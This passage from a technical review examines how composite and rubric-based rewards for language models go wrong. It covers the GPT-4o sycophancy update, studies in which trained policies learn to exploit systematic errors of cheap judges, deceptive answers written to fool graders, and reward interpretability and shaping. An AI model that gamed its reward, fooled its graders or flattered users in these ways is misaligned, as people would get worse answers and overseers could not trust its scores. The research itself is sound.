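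Developers can't rule out such side effects by checking the reward on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a reward that adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality. Removing length from the reward changes the ideal policy's confidence by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})/\beta$ and its quality by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})/\beta$. By varying these covariances, which are those of the starting model, they construct one case in which the correction works and another in which it lowers quality. The reward and the test data are the same in both cases, so no score computed from the test data can distinguish them.

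### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loss of locality in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

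The company usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update changed the use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI states definitely that the update was noticeably more sycophantic and that it included the new reward signal. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the model in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update.

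The account is more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed once they were combined. In this assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The account also reports cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that this happened broadly. It includes neither the reward weights nor results with individual changes removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

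The explanation is plausible because, in the ideal policy, the effects of reward changes add up in log-odds, and small increases in log-odds can produce large increases in percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of answers are sycophantic and that each of three changes raises the log-odds of such answers by 1.3. One change alone would raise the share to about 7%, which a developer could easily overlook. All three together would raise it to about 50%. The new reward signal would also have reduced the relative influence of the existing ones.

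A behaviour is easier to protect from other changes if the reward measures it directly. In GPT-4o, a broad signal seems to have restrained sycophancy incidentally. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, sycophancy had its own item in the reward, so they could see its weight and set a penalty deliberately.

### When to expect locality

Changing one component is most likely to change only the behaviour it names when that component matters on prompts where the other behaviours rarely come up, such as political questions or harmful requests. It also helps if changes are small and made one at a time, and if the policy already shows the other behaviours almost always or almost never. Other behaviours are more likely to change if optimisation is strong, if several components are changed at once, or if important behaviours have no component.

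Changing the weights can separate two behaviours that occur in the same answers only if the policy can produce one without the other. It can't, for example, give someone full instructions for a harmful act without enabling harm. But the health assistant can cite a source in plain language, so its developers could add a penalty on jargon when they raise the citation weight. In the earlier example, a penalty about a third as large as the increase in the citation weight would keep jargon roughly constant, at least for small changes.

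Such compensation works only for side effects that someone has measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting answers with the changed reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone away without moving somewhere else.

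For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would prevent training from increasing it. On prompts where the user is wrong, the reward subtracts

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

from every answer that agrees with the user. Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If $\lambda$ is positive, the ideal policy agrees exactly as often as the starting model did. The penalty also leaves the relative odds of any two agreeing answers unchanged, and likewise for any two correcting ones. Even so, if the agreeing answers are also the warmer ones, the policy will become less warm.

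Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a policy with this correction. The correction requires a component that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies an opinion or an answer endorses it through selective framing. They warn that training against an imperfect detector may lead the policy to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

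## Component errors and how a trained model exploits them

Every reward component makes errors, and how much an error matters in training depends largely on whether the policy can cause it. Random errors have nothing to do with the content of the answer, as when a judge gives different verdicts on two readings of the same text. Systematic errors recur whenever an answer has a particular feature. The policy controls the features of its answers, so it can learn during training to trigger systematic errors more often.

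### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge wrongly credits a bad answer with probability $f$ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability $m$. If both errors are random, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=f+(1-f-m)\,q$$

where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Good answers still score higher on average as long as $f$ and $m$ add up to less than 1. The errors shrink the difference, so training needs more samples, but it still moves in the right direction.

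A systematic error of the same size does more damage. Say the health assistant's safety judge should credit answers that name the warning signs. Before training, 10% of the answers name them, 20% say only that serious symptoms need attention, and 70% do neither. The KL penalty is weak enough that one point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by 100. The ideal policy then looks like this:

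| Judge | Wrong verdicts before training | Answers that name the signs after training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Reverses 20% of its verdicts at random | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Always credits the vague answers | 20% | 33% | 65% |

Both faulty judges start with the same error rate. The last judge's rate more than triples, although the judge hasn't changed, because the policy has learned to write the answers that this judge gets wrong. Weakening the KL penalty further would let the policy overcome the random errors completely, but with the systematic error, two thirds of the credited answers would still be vague.

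*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: mistakes in grading a fixed set of answers only add noise, but a systematic mistake during training gives the policy an incentive to exploit it. Random mistakes seem to do little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), reversing up to 20% of the test results on coding tasks left performance within about one point of training without noise, but that noise was artificial, and real judges' mistakes aren't random.

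### Training with cheap judges

Plesner and colleagues therefore tested judges that made natural errors. They screened 52 language models and chose 12 to supply rewards for training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training prompts came from HealthBench and from PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with expert rubrics. Three frontier models then graded the trained Qwen3 models' answers to other prompts against those prompts' rubrics.

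Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B was an excellent judge for the 8-billion-parameter policy. On average, policies trained with it scored 1.0 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and they achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference judges. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. They also tried choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy. Policies trained with judges chosen this way scored 2.7 points below the best on average. On the full HealthBench mix, they scored 6.2 points below and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

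The number of errors a judge made did not fully predict how useful it was for training. On HealthBench's hard prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with the reference judges (an F1 of 0.76 for both). Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy below its untrained score. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, Qwen3 8B was grading a copy of itself. Plesner and colleagues don't establish why it failed. One plausible reason is that agreement measures a judge's errors on fixed answers but doesn't show which of those errors a policy can learn to trigger.

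They also didn't test specifically for reward hacking, so "good enough" means the policies scored well when better judges applied the rubrics.

### Gains that other judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking directly by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics for each prompt. They compared a weak and a strong training judge with a panel of three frontier models that took no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains.

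Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then measured how many of these the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on medical questions with the weak judge, the rate followed almost the same course as with the smaller model, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

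A rising rate doesn't by itself prove exploitation. A judge that errs at random also credits some criteria wrongly at each check, and these errors make up a growing share of new credits as real improvement slows. But random errors wouldn't keep raising the judge's average score. The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, which suggests that the policy was learning to cause the judge's errors. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

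Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to describe the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and grouped the causes into three categories:

- **Partly met criteria (36%):** the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some.
- **Unstated content (35%):** the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out.
- **Loose matching (29%):** the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

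The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. A better judge therefore seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, this probability gets closer to the probability with the rubric. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the weak judge's reward gave no sign that training should stop.

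### Why both results can be true

A cheap judge is not necessarily a poor one, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether a poor judge matters. Plesner and colleagues list GPT-OSS-20B at about 8 cents per 1,000 tasks, and it agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on more than 90% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel much less often. Both studies also found that very weak judges can do harm.

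They also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues compared policies trained with different judges at the end of training. This comparison shows how much quality a developer gives up by choosing a cheaper judge, but not how much of the reward a policy earned through the judge's mistakes. A policy can exploit its judge and still improve, and the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini did improve at first by the panel's standards.

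Training length may also matter, because a shorter run may end before exploitation outweighs real progress. The HealthBench runs of Plesner and colleagues used about 12,000 prompts, counting repeats, while the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues used about 63,000. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by continuing the cheap-judge runs, so a developer who relies on a cheap judge should check the policy against other judges as training goes on.

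### Whether more components create more openings

Splitting a reward into components makes it more likely that a policy can exploit some error, but much less likely that it can exploit the whole reward. If each judgment has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, a single overall score has a 5% chance of a flaw that affects the entire reward. With 15 equally weighted criteria and independent flaws, there is a 54% chance that at least one is exploitable, but each affects only a fifteenth of the reward. The expected share of the reward open to exploitation is 5% in both cases.

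This benefit depends on the flaws being independent, and they usually aren't when one judge grades every criterion. A judge that marks partly met criteria as met will probably do so throughout the rubric, so one flaw can earn the policy credit on many items. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics in all their main runs, so their results don't show whether a policy would have exploited a single overall rating more or less.

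Splitting a reward into components probably protects best when the components work in different ways. An answer that misleads a judge usually won't also pass a program check, unless the check itself depends on a language model.

### Program checks inside a rubric

Yu and colleagues designed robust rubric rewards for models that answer questions about images. The rewards use program checks for as many criteria as possible. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge model grades the remaining criteria. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the policy's answer. Neither model is given the image, because it might work out the solution itself and give credit for something the policy never wrote.

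To test this design, Yu and colleagues created 1,000 bad answers and measured how often the grader gave them undeserved credit. The set included answers that contained reasoning but no final answer, and answers written to deceive the grader.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
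| Without program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With correct values and images visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The methods are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only on those would miss the difference that matters in training and might well drop the program checks.

But the protection is modest. Even with the full method, deceptive answers earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the program-checked criteria and 13.7% of the judged ones. A program check is only as reliable as the language model that extracts its input. These figures don't show that judges are safer, though, because the programs and judges assessed different criteria.

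Policies trained with the full method also averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data, than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. Several changes contributed to this gain, including a gate on the essential criteria. The test of undeserved credit used prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often a policy would find new ways to get such credit during training.

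### Disagreement between judges

If two judges make different mistakes, their disagreements can reveal some of those mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five judges, keeping the rubrics the same. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Depending on the judge, the trained model scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

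The highest of these scores came from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the reward-hacking study. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers here, which could favour policies trained to get high scores from it. Liu and colleagues had a model from another family regrade the answers and got a similar ranking.

Averaging two judges' ratings didn't help. The judges produced scores of 0.296 and 0.338 separately and 0.307 together. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers excluded answers on which the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of all answers. They did this by giving each excluded answer the average reward of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

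Their best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges. It combined the filter with a weight for each judge's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the five possible ratings:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\text{rating})}$$

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a weight of 1, and one that splits it evenly between ratings of 1 and 5 gets a weight of 0.2. Without the filter, this weighting scored 0.330, lower than either judge alone.

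It is unclear how reliable these gains are. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model trained without the filter scored 0.314. With the filter, the score was 0.273 when 2% of answers were dropped, 0.330 at 5%, and 0.301 at 9%. There is no obvious reason for the filter itself to have such an erratic effect, so differences between training runs probably explain some of the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers repeated training with five random seeds. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

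Filtering by disagreement also misses errors that both judges make, and weak and strong judges make similar mistakes, which suggests that many errors are shared. The filter can discard correct warnings too. If only one judge notices that an answer tells someone with a stiff neck and fever to stay in bed, the filter drops the answer and training no longer discourages it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend separate safety audits.

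### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge without errors can reward only what the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier models compare the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them.

Training raised the completeness of the policy's answers by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, but every other score fell: factual correctness by 0.85 points, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on scientific ones, but didn't reverse it.

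The content of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of their weight was on whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on whether its claims were true or it left out unwanted material. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for included content and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for true claims and omitted material. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics. The rubric-free judges were also language models, so people might weigh completeness and conciseness differently.

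Scores on HealthBench improved in the same run, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is on things a response should include. HealthBench can show that a policy satisfies rubrics it hasn't trained on, but it is less useful for detecting faults that rubrics tend to leave out. The same applies to the evaluations in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

Excessive length is the easiest of these faults to correct, because a program can measure it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 43% of the answers from the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached a 4,000-character limit. Adding a length penalty reduced this to 0.2% and raised the HealthBench score slightly. No simple program can detect irrelevant or subtly false statements.

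### The omitted-attribute argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a general argument for why omissions are dangerous. It goes roughly like this:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. An AI system's reward lists only some of these attributes and rises with each of them.
3. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another.
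4. Reducing an omitted attribute frees resources without lowering the reward. The system can use those resources to increase a listed attribute, so it continues until the omitted attribute is as low as possible. If the attribute has no minimum, it falls without bound.
5. If the listed attributes bring diminishing benefits while the loss from the omitted one keeps growing, total value eventually falls without bound too.

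For example, suppose people's utility is $U=-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$, resources require $a+b\le 0$, and the reward counts only $a$. The system starts at $a=-2$ and $b=2$, where utility is about −7.5. As it raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, the reward keeps rising, but utility rises only until both are 0, where it reaches its maximum of −2. Utility then falls to about −7.5 at $a=2$ and −54.6 at $a=4$.

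The argument assumes that the attributes compete, that the omitted ones can fall very low, and that optimisation continues for long enough. These assumptions only partly hold for language models. Completeness competes with conciseness for the reader's attention, but accuracy and clear explanations can improve together. Answers also have a maximum length, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, so omitted attributes can fall a long way but not without limit.

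A longer rubric protects the attributes it adds and leaves fewer for the policy to sacrifice, but the argument still applies if even one valued attribute is omitted. If the reward in the example also included $b$, but people valued a third attribute $c$ that shared the same resources, the system would reduce $c$ to increase the other two.

Some omissions are also hard to avoid. A doctor can list the facts that a good answer about headaches should include, but can't list every way an answer could mislead. A broad criterion such as "contains nothing misleading" covers more of these, but judges grade such vague criteria less reliably. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as optimisation proceeds. For a rubric, this would mean reading the policy's new answers during training and adding criteria for the faults that appear.

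### Vetoes and rules learned from preferences

Some rubrics list likely faults in advance. For *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria for about 50,000 questions about images, including "pitfalls" that describe typical hallucinations or mistakes in reasoning. If the judge confirms a pitfall, a veto cancels the answer's credit for the correct result and for every other criterion.

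Tian and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on four benchmark scores, compared with 66.3 when the reward covered only the final answer. They didn't report results without the veto, so its contribution to the gain is unknown. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether the model committed fewer of the listed faults. A veto can't prevent faults that nobody listed, and it makes the judge's errors more harmful because one false alarm cancels all the credit for a good answer.

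*AutoRule* (2025) searches preference data for missing criteria. A reasoning model explains why one answer in each pair was better, and a language model turns these explanations into a common list of rules. During training, the share of rules that an answer satisfies adds to its score from a learned reward model. In the reported tests, this method led to higher win rates than training with the same reward model alone. A win rate measures overall preference, though, and doesn't show whether the list is complete. If raters never noticed a fault, their choices contain no evidence for a rule against it.

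Another approach keeps the overall score and uses attributes to improve it. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (July 2025) describes a network with one head for an overall score, fitted to comparisons, and other heads for separate attributes, fitted to ratings. Training the heads together shapes the layers they share, and it made the overall score more resistant to reward hacking on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. This is evidence that attribute ratings can make a reward more robust even when only the overall score is used for training the policy. But the attribute heads can't capture qualities that nobody rated.

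### Preparing for the worst case

Developers can also assume that their reward is incomplete and limit how far the policy relies on it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the available reward has a known correlation $r$ with the true one, measured on the behaviour of a starting policy. Many possible true rewards fit this description. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The true improvement over the starting policy is then at least

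$$r\bar R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar R^2}$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average gain in the available reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. Both the gain and the improvement are in standard deviations. With $r=0.4$ and a gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.11 if $\chi^2$ is 1.1. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the bound is −0.52, so the same gain in reward could come with a real loss. The method therefore favours gains that need little change in behaviour.

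The guarantee holds only if $r$ is right and the policy never does anything the starting policy wouldn't. In practice developers don't know $r$, and Liu and colleagues chose it by trying several values and comparing worst-case results. They tested the method on simulated traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control, a gardening task and language model training. Its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method that penalises departures from the starting policy. The language model test used a small reward model as the available reward and a larger one as the true reward. Neither had separate components, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a rubric.

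A second version of the method is closer to a composite reward. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and looks for the worst possible weights. Developers can also use these weights to see which features the policy handles worst. This version did best when the list of features was right, but it did worse when the true reward included features missing from the list. The general version, which doesn't need a list, was barely affected.

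## What it means for a reward to be interpretable

People use "interpretable" to mean readable, reliable, and other things. A readable reward isn't necessarily reliable, because a policy can exploit it even when anyone can read every criterion in it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word has no agreed meaning in machine learning, and that any claim about interpretability needs a specific definition.

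Lipton separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can use an input and the model's parameters to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether we can prove that it always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these distinctions to sort its models. But Lipton was writing about models that make predictions. People read a reward partly to learn about the policy it will train, so rewards need a slightly different list.

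### Four claims and their tests

Someone who calls a reward interpretable may be making any of these claims:

1. A person can work out the score by hand.
2. Each part has a meaning of its own.
3. Each part's name is accurate.
4. A person can use the reward to predict what the trained policy will do.

A reward is simulatable if people can work out the score it would give an answer. Researchers can test this by giving people the reward's definition and some new answers to score within a time limit, then measuring how far their scores are from the real ones. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a similar test for mathematical formulas, with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

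A reward is decomposable if each of its parts has its own meaning. A part passes this test if people who read only its description agree on how to score an answer, and can say how the total changes when that part's score rises and the others stay the same. The criterion "names a stiff neck as a warning sign" would probably pass, but an unlabelled output of a neural network would fail, even though it is a separate number.

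Even when people agree on a component's description, the component may not follow it. A name is accurate if the component's scores match an independent measurement of the named quality, such as doctors' judgments for a component called "medical accuracy". Even familiar words can be inaccurate. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that selectors attributed to "leadership" or "originality", when these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

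An experimenter can test whether a reward helps people predict behaviour by showing them the reward and some answers from the starting policy, then asking how the trained policy will behave. The experimenter then trains the policy and compares its behaviour with the forecasts. A second group should see only the starting policy's answers, because otherwise forecasts that people could make without the reward, such as "the answers will improve", would count in the reward's favour.

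Algorithmic transparency helps less with prediction than one might expect. For a given reward and starting model, the KL-penalised objective has exactly one ideal policy, so in theory we know which policy training leads to. But we can't tell from this what that policy's answers will look like.

### Three rewards that pass different tests

| Reward | Can people work out the score? | Do the parts have meanings? | Are the names accurate? | Can people predict the policy? |
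|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match check | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the name is "matches the answer key" | Only that more answers will match |
| Weighted sum of 300 readable items | Not in practice | Yes | Each item needs its own check | In part |
| Judge told to reward good answers | No | No | "Good" is too vague to check | Only from experience with the judge |

Suppose the health assistant practises on dosing exercises, and a check gives 1 point if the final answer is exactly "300 mg" and 0 otherwise. Anyone can work out the score. "Matches the answer key" is an accurate name for the check, while "correct answer" would be slightly wrong because "0.3 g" is the same dose but scores 0. The policy could earn the point by multiplying the dose per kilogram by the child's weight, by remembering the exercise, or by copying the result from a page it retrieved. These methods all score 1 here, but they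 can give different doses for a child with a different weight. Someone who understands the check completely still can't predict which method the policy will learn.

A weighted sum of 300 items, about the size of the full list by Gaebler and colleagues, requires 300 multiplications and 299 additions per answer. A person taking five seconds for each operation would need about 50 minutes, even if the items were already scored. Lipton argues more generally that a large enough linear model or list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

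However, he also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the work needed for one output, and long rubrics look more interpretable by the second measure. For any particular question, most items don't apply. If two answers about headaches differ on only six items, six products account for the whole gap between their rewards. People can therefore check a single comparison without keeping the whole reward in mind. It is harder to predict what changing the weights will do. In the steering experiments, changing the political weights moved the policies' political lean as expected, but raising the helpfulness weights also increased harm.

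A judge told to "reward good answers" has the shortest description of the three but is the hardest to interpret. The instruction contains almost none of the standard, which depends on the judge's parameters, so replacing the judge changes the reward even if the instruction stays the same. Longer instructions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Gaebler and colleagues observe that even detailed principles leave a lot of room in how a judge rewards particular behaviour and balances competing considerations.

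Still, a developer who has seen similar judges favour long answers can predict that the policy's answers will get longer, even if they can't work out any individual score. The other kinds of interpretability are therefore neither necessary for good predictions nor, as the exact-match check shows, sufficient.

### Many weightings for nearly the same total

When components are correlated, very different weights can produce almost the same reward. Suppose one criterion scores whether an answer names the warning signs, and another scores whether it says when to seek care. Good answers usually do both. The two scores have a correlation of 0.97 across the first four answers below.

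| Answer | Warning signs | When to seek care | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Weights 1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.30 |

All four weightings rank the first four answers in the same order, even the one that penalises advice about when to seek care, a penalty that a reader would probably take for a mistake. Answer 5 lists the warning signs but includes little about what to do about them, and its totals range from 0.18 to 1.30 depending on the weighting.

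In general, moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one component to the other changes an answer's total by $\delta(x_1-x_2)$. If both components have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the standard deviation of this change is

$$\delta\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

which is $0.24\,\delta\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.97 and $1.41\,\delta\sigma$ at zero. As long as the answers resemble the first four, the choice of weights hardly matters. But training changes the answers, and a policy that finds it easier to name warning signs than to give advice will start to write answers like the fifth.

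Designers know the weights they choose themselves. Weights that a program fits to rankings are harder to interpret, because different weightings may fit the data almost equally well. A positive weight on sycophancy, like the one in Gemma's fitted reward, could in principle partly reflect other items that overlap with it. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

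The total doesn't determine the components either, because

$$r_1+r_2=(r_1+f)+(r_2-f)$$

for any function $f$. If training uses only the sum, both breakdowns train the same policy, so a breakdown is one description of the reward among many. This changes if training normalises each component separately, as GDPO does, because two breakdowns of the same total can then give different advantages.

### Potential-based shaping

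Rewards can also look different and still favour the same behaviour when an agent gets them step by step. Potential-based shaping changes a reward $r$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and ends up in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each situation a number, provided that final situations get 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

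Suppose the health assistant has to search for a guideline, read it and answer, and earns 1 point for a correct answer. Let the potential be 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the search and 0.9 after reading, with no discounting:

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Read | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answer correctly | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
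| Total | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

If the assistant instead answers wrongly immediately, it gets 0 under the original reward and −0.2 under the shaped one. The intermediate potentials cancel, so every course of action from the same start scores 0.2 lower under the shaped reward. Yet the original gives credit only for the correct answer, while the shaped version seems to give far more credit for searching and reading than for being right.

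*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards can't be detected from various kinds of data. Even unlimited comparisons of complete episodes, with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, leave some potential-based shaping undetermined. Comparisons that include fragments of episodes would remove this ambiguity, but only if people judge each fragment by the reward earned within it.

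If an answer gets a single reward at the end, the potentials of the partial answers cancel, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. That constant has no effect under the Bradley-Terry model or with a group baseline. Shaping becomes a problem for people trying to interpret the reward when the policy takes many steps and earns reward along the way, as conversational agents and agents with tools can.

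Skalse and colleagues also show that rewards with the same optimal policy in one environment can have different optimal policies in another. Suppose a database search succeeds half the time. Searching is then worth 0.5 on average whether the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure or the reverse. If the database improves and 90% of searches succeed, searching is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. A developer who looked only at the policy trained before the improvement couldn't have told the two rewards apart.

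### Simplifying a reward before people read it

If many rewards are equivalent, people may as well look at the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for it automatically. Their program adds potential-based shaping to a reward and adjusts the potential to minimise one of two costs:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t)\big],\qquad J_{\text{smooth}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t-r_{t+1})\big]$$

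Here $r_t$ is the shaped reward at step $t$, and $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. The sparse cost is low when rewards are close to zero at most steps, which leaves a reader few large values to look at. The smooth cost is low when rewards change little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. Neither cost captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several simplified versions. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it also works when the reward is a neural network.

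In a 10-by-10 grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave obscured it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and the program recovered a reward close to the original each time. It did much worse with rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or preferences. In the grid, these still looked noisy after simplification. For mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise.

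The program could remove pure shaping from the true mountain-car reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards was probably real error. However, they judged readability by looking at the plots themselves and didn't test it on anyone else.

Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, but shaping can make a good policy easier or harder for training to find. In the guideline example, the shaped reward gives an assistant credit for searching even if it never answers correctly, while the original reward gives that assistant nothing to learn from. So training on the simplified reward that people read could produce a different policy than training on the reward the developer uses.

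For a language model with one reward per answer, this kind of simplification does little more than subtract each prompt's average score. One could extend the idea to correlated components by showing readers the fewest weights that give nearly the same total. In the warning-sign example, a weight of 1 on warning signs alone ranks the first four answers correctly. But this version only approximates the original reward, and it would score the fifth answer 0.9, which would hide the fault that the policy is most likely to learn.

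### Reading an agent's expected rewards

Some of the best evidence on whether any of this helps people comes from games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four places each turn. The agent's reward had six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. For each part, a separate network predicted how much future reward of that kind each action would bring, and the agent chose the action with the highest total.

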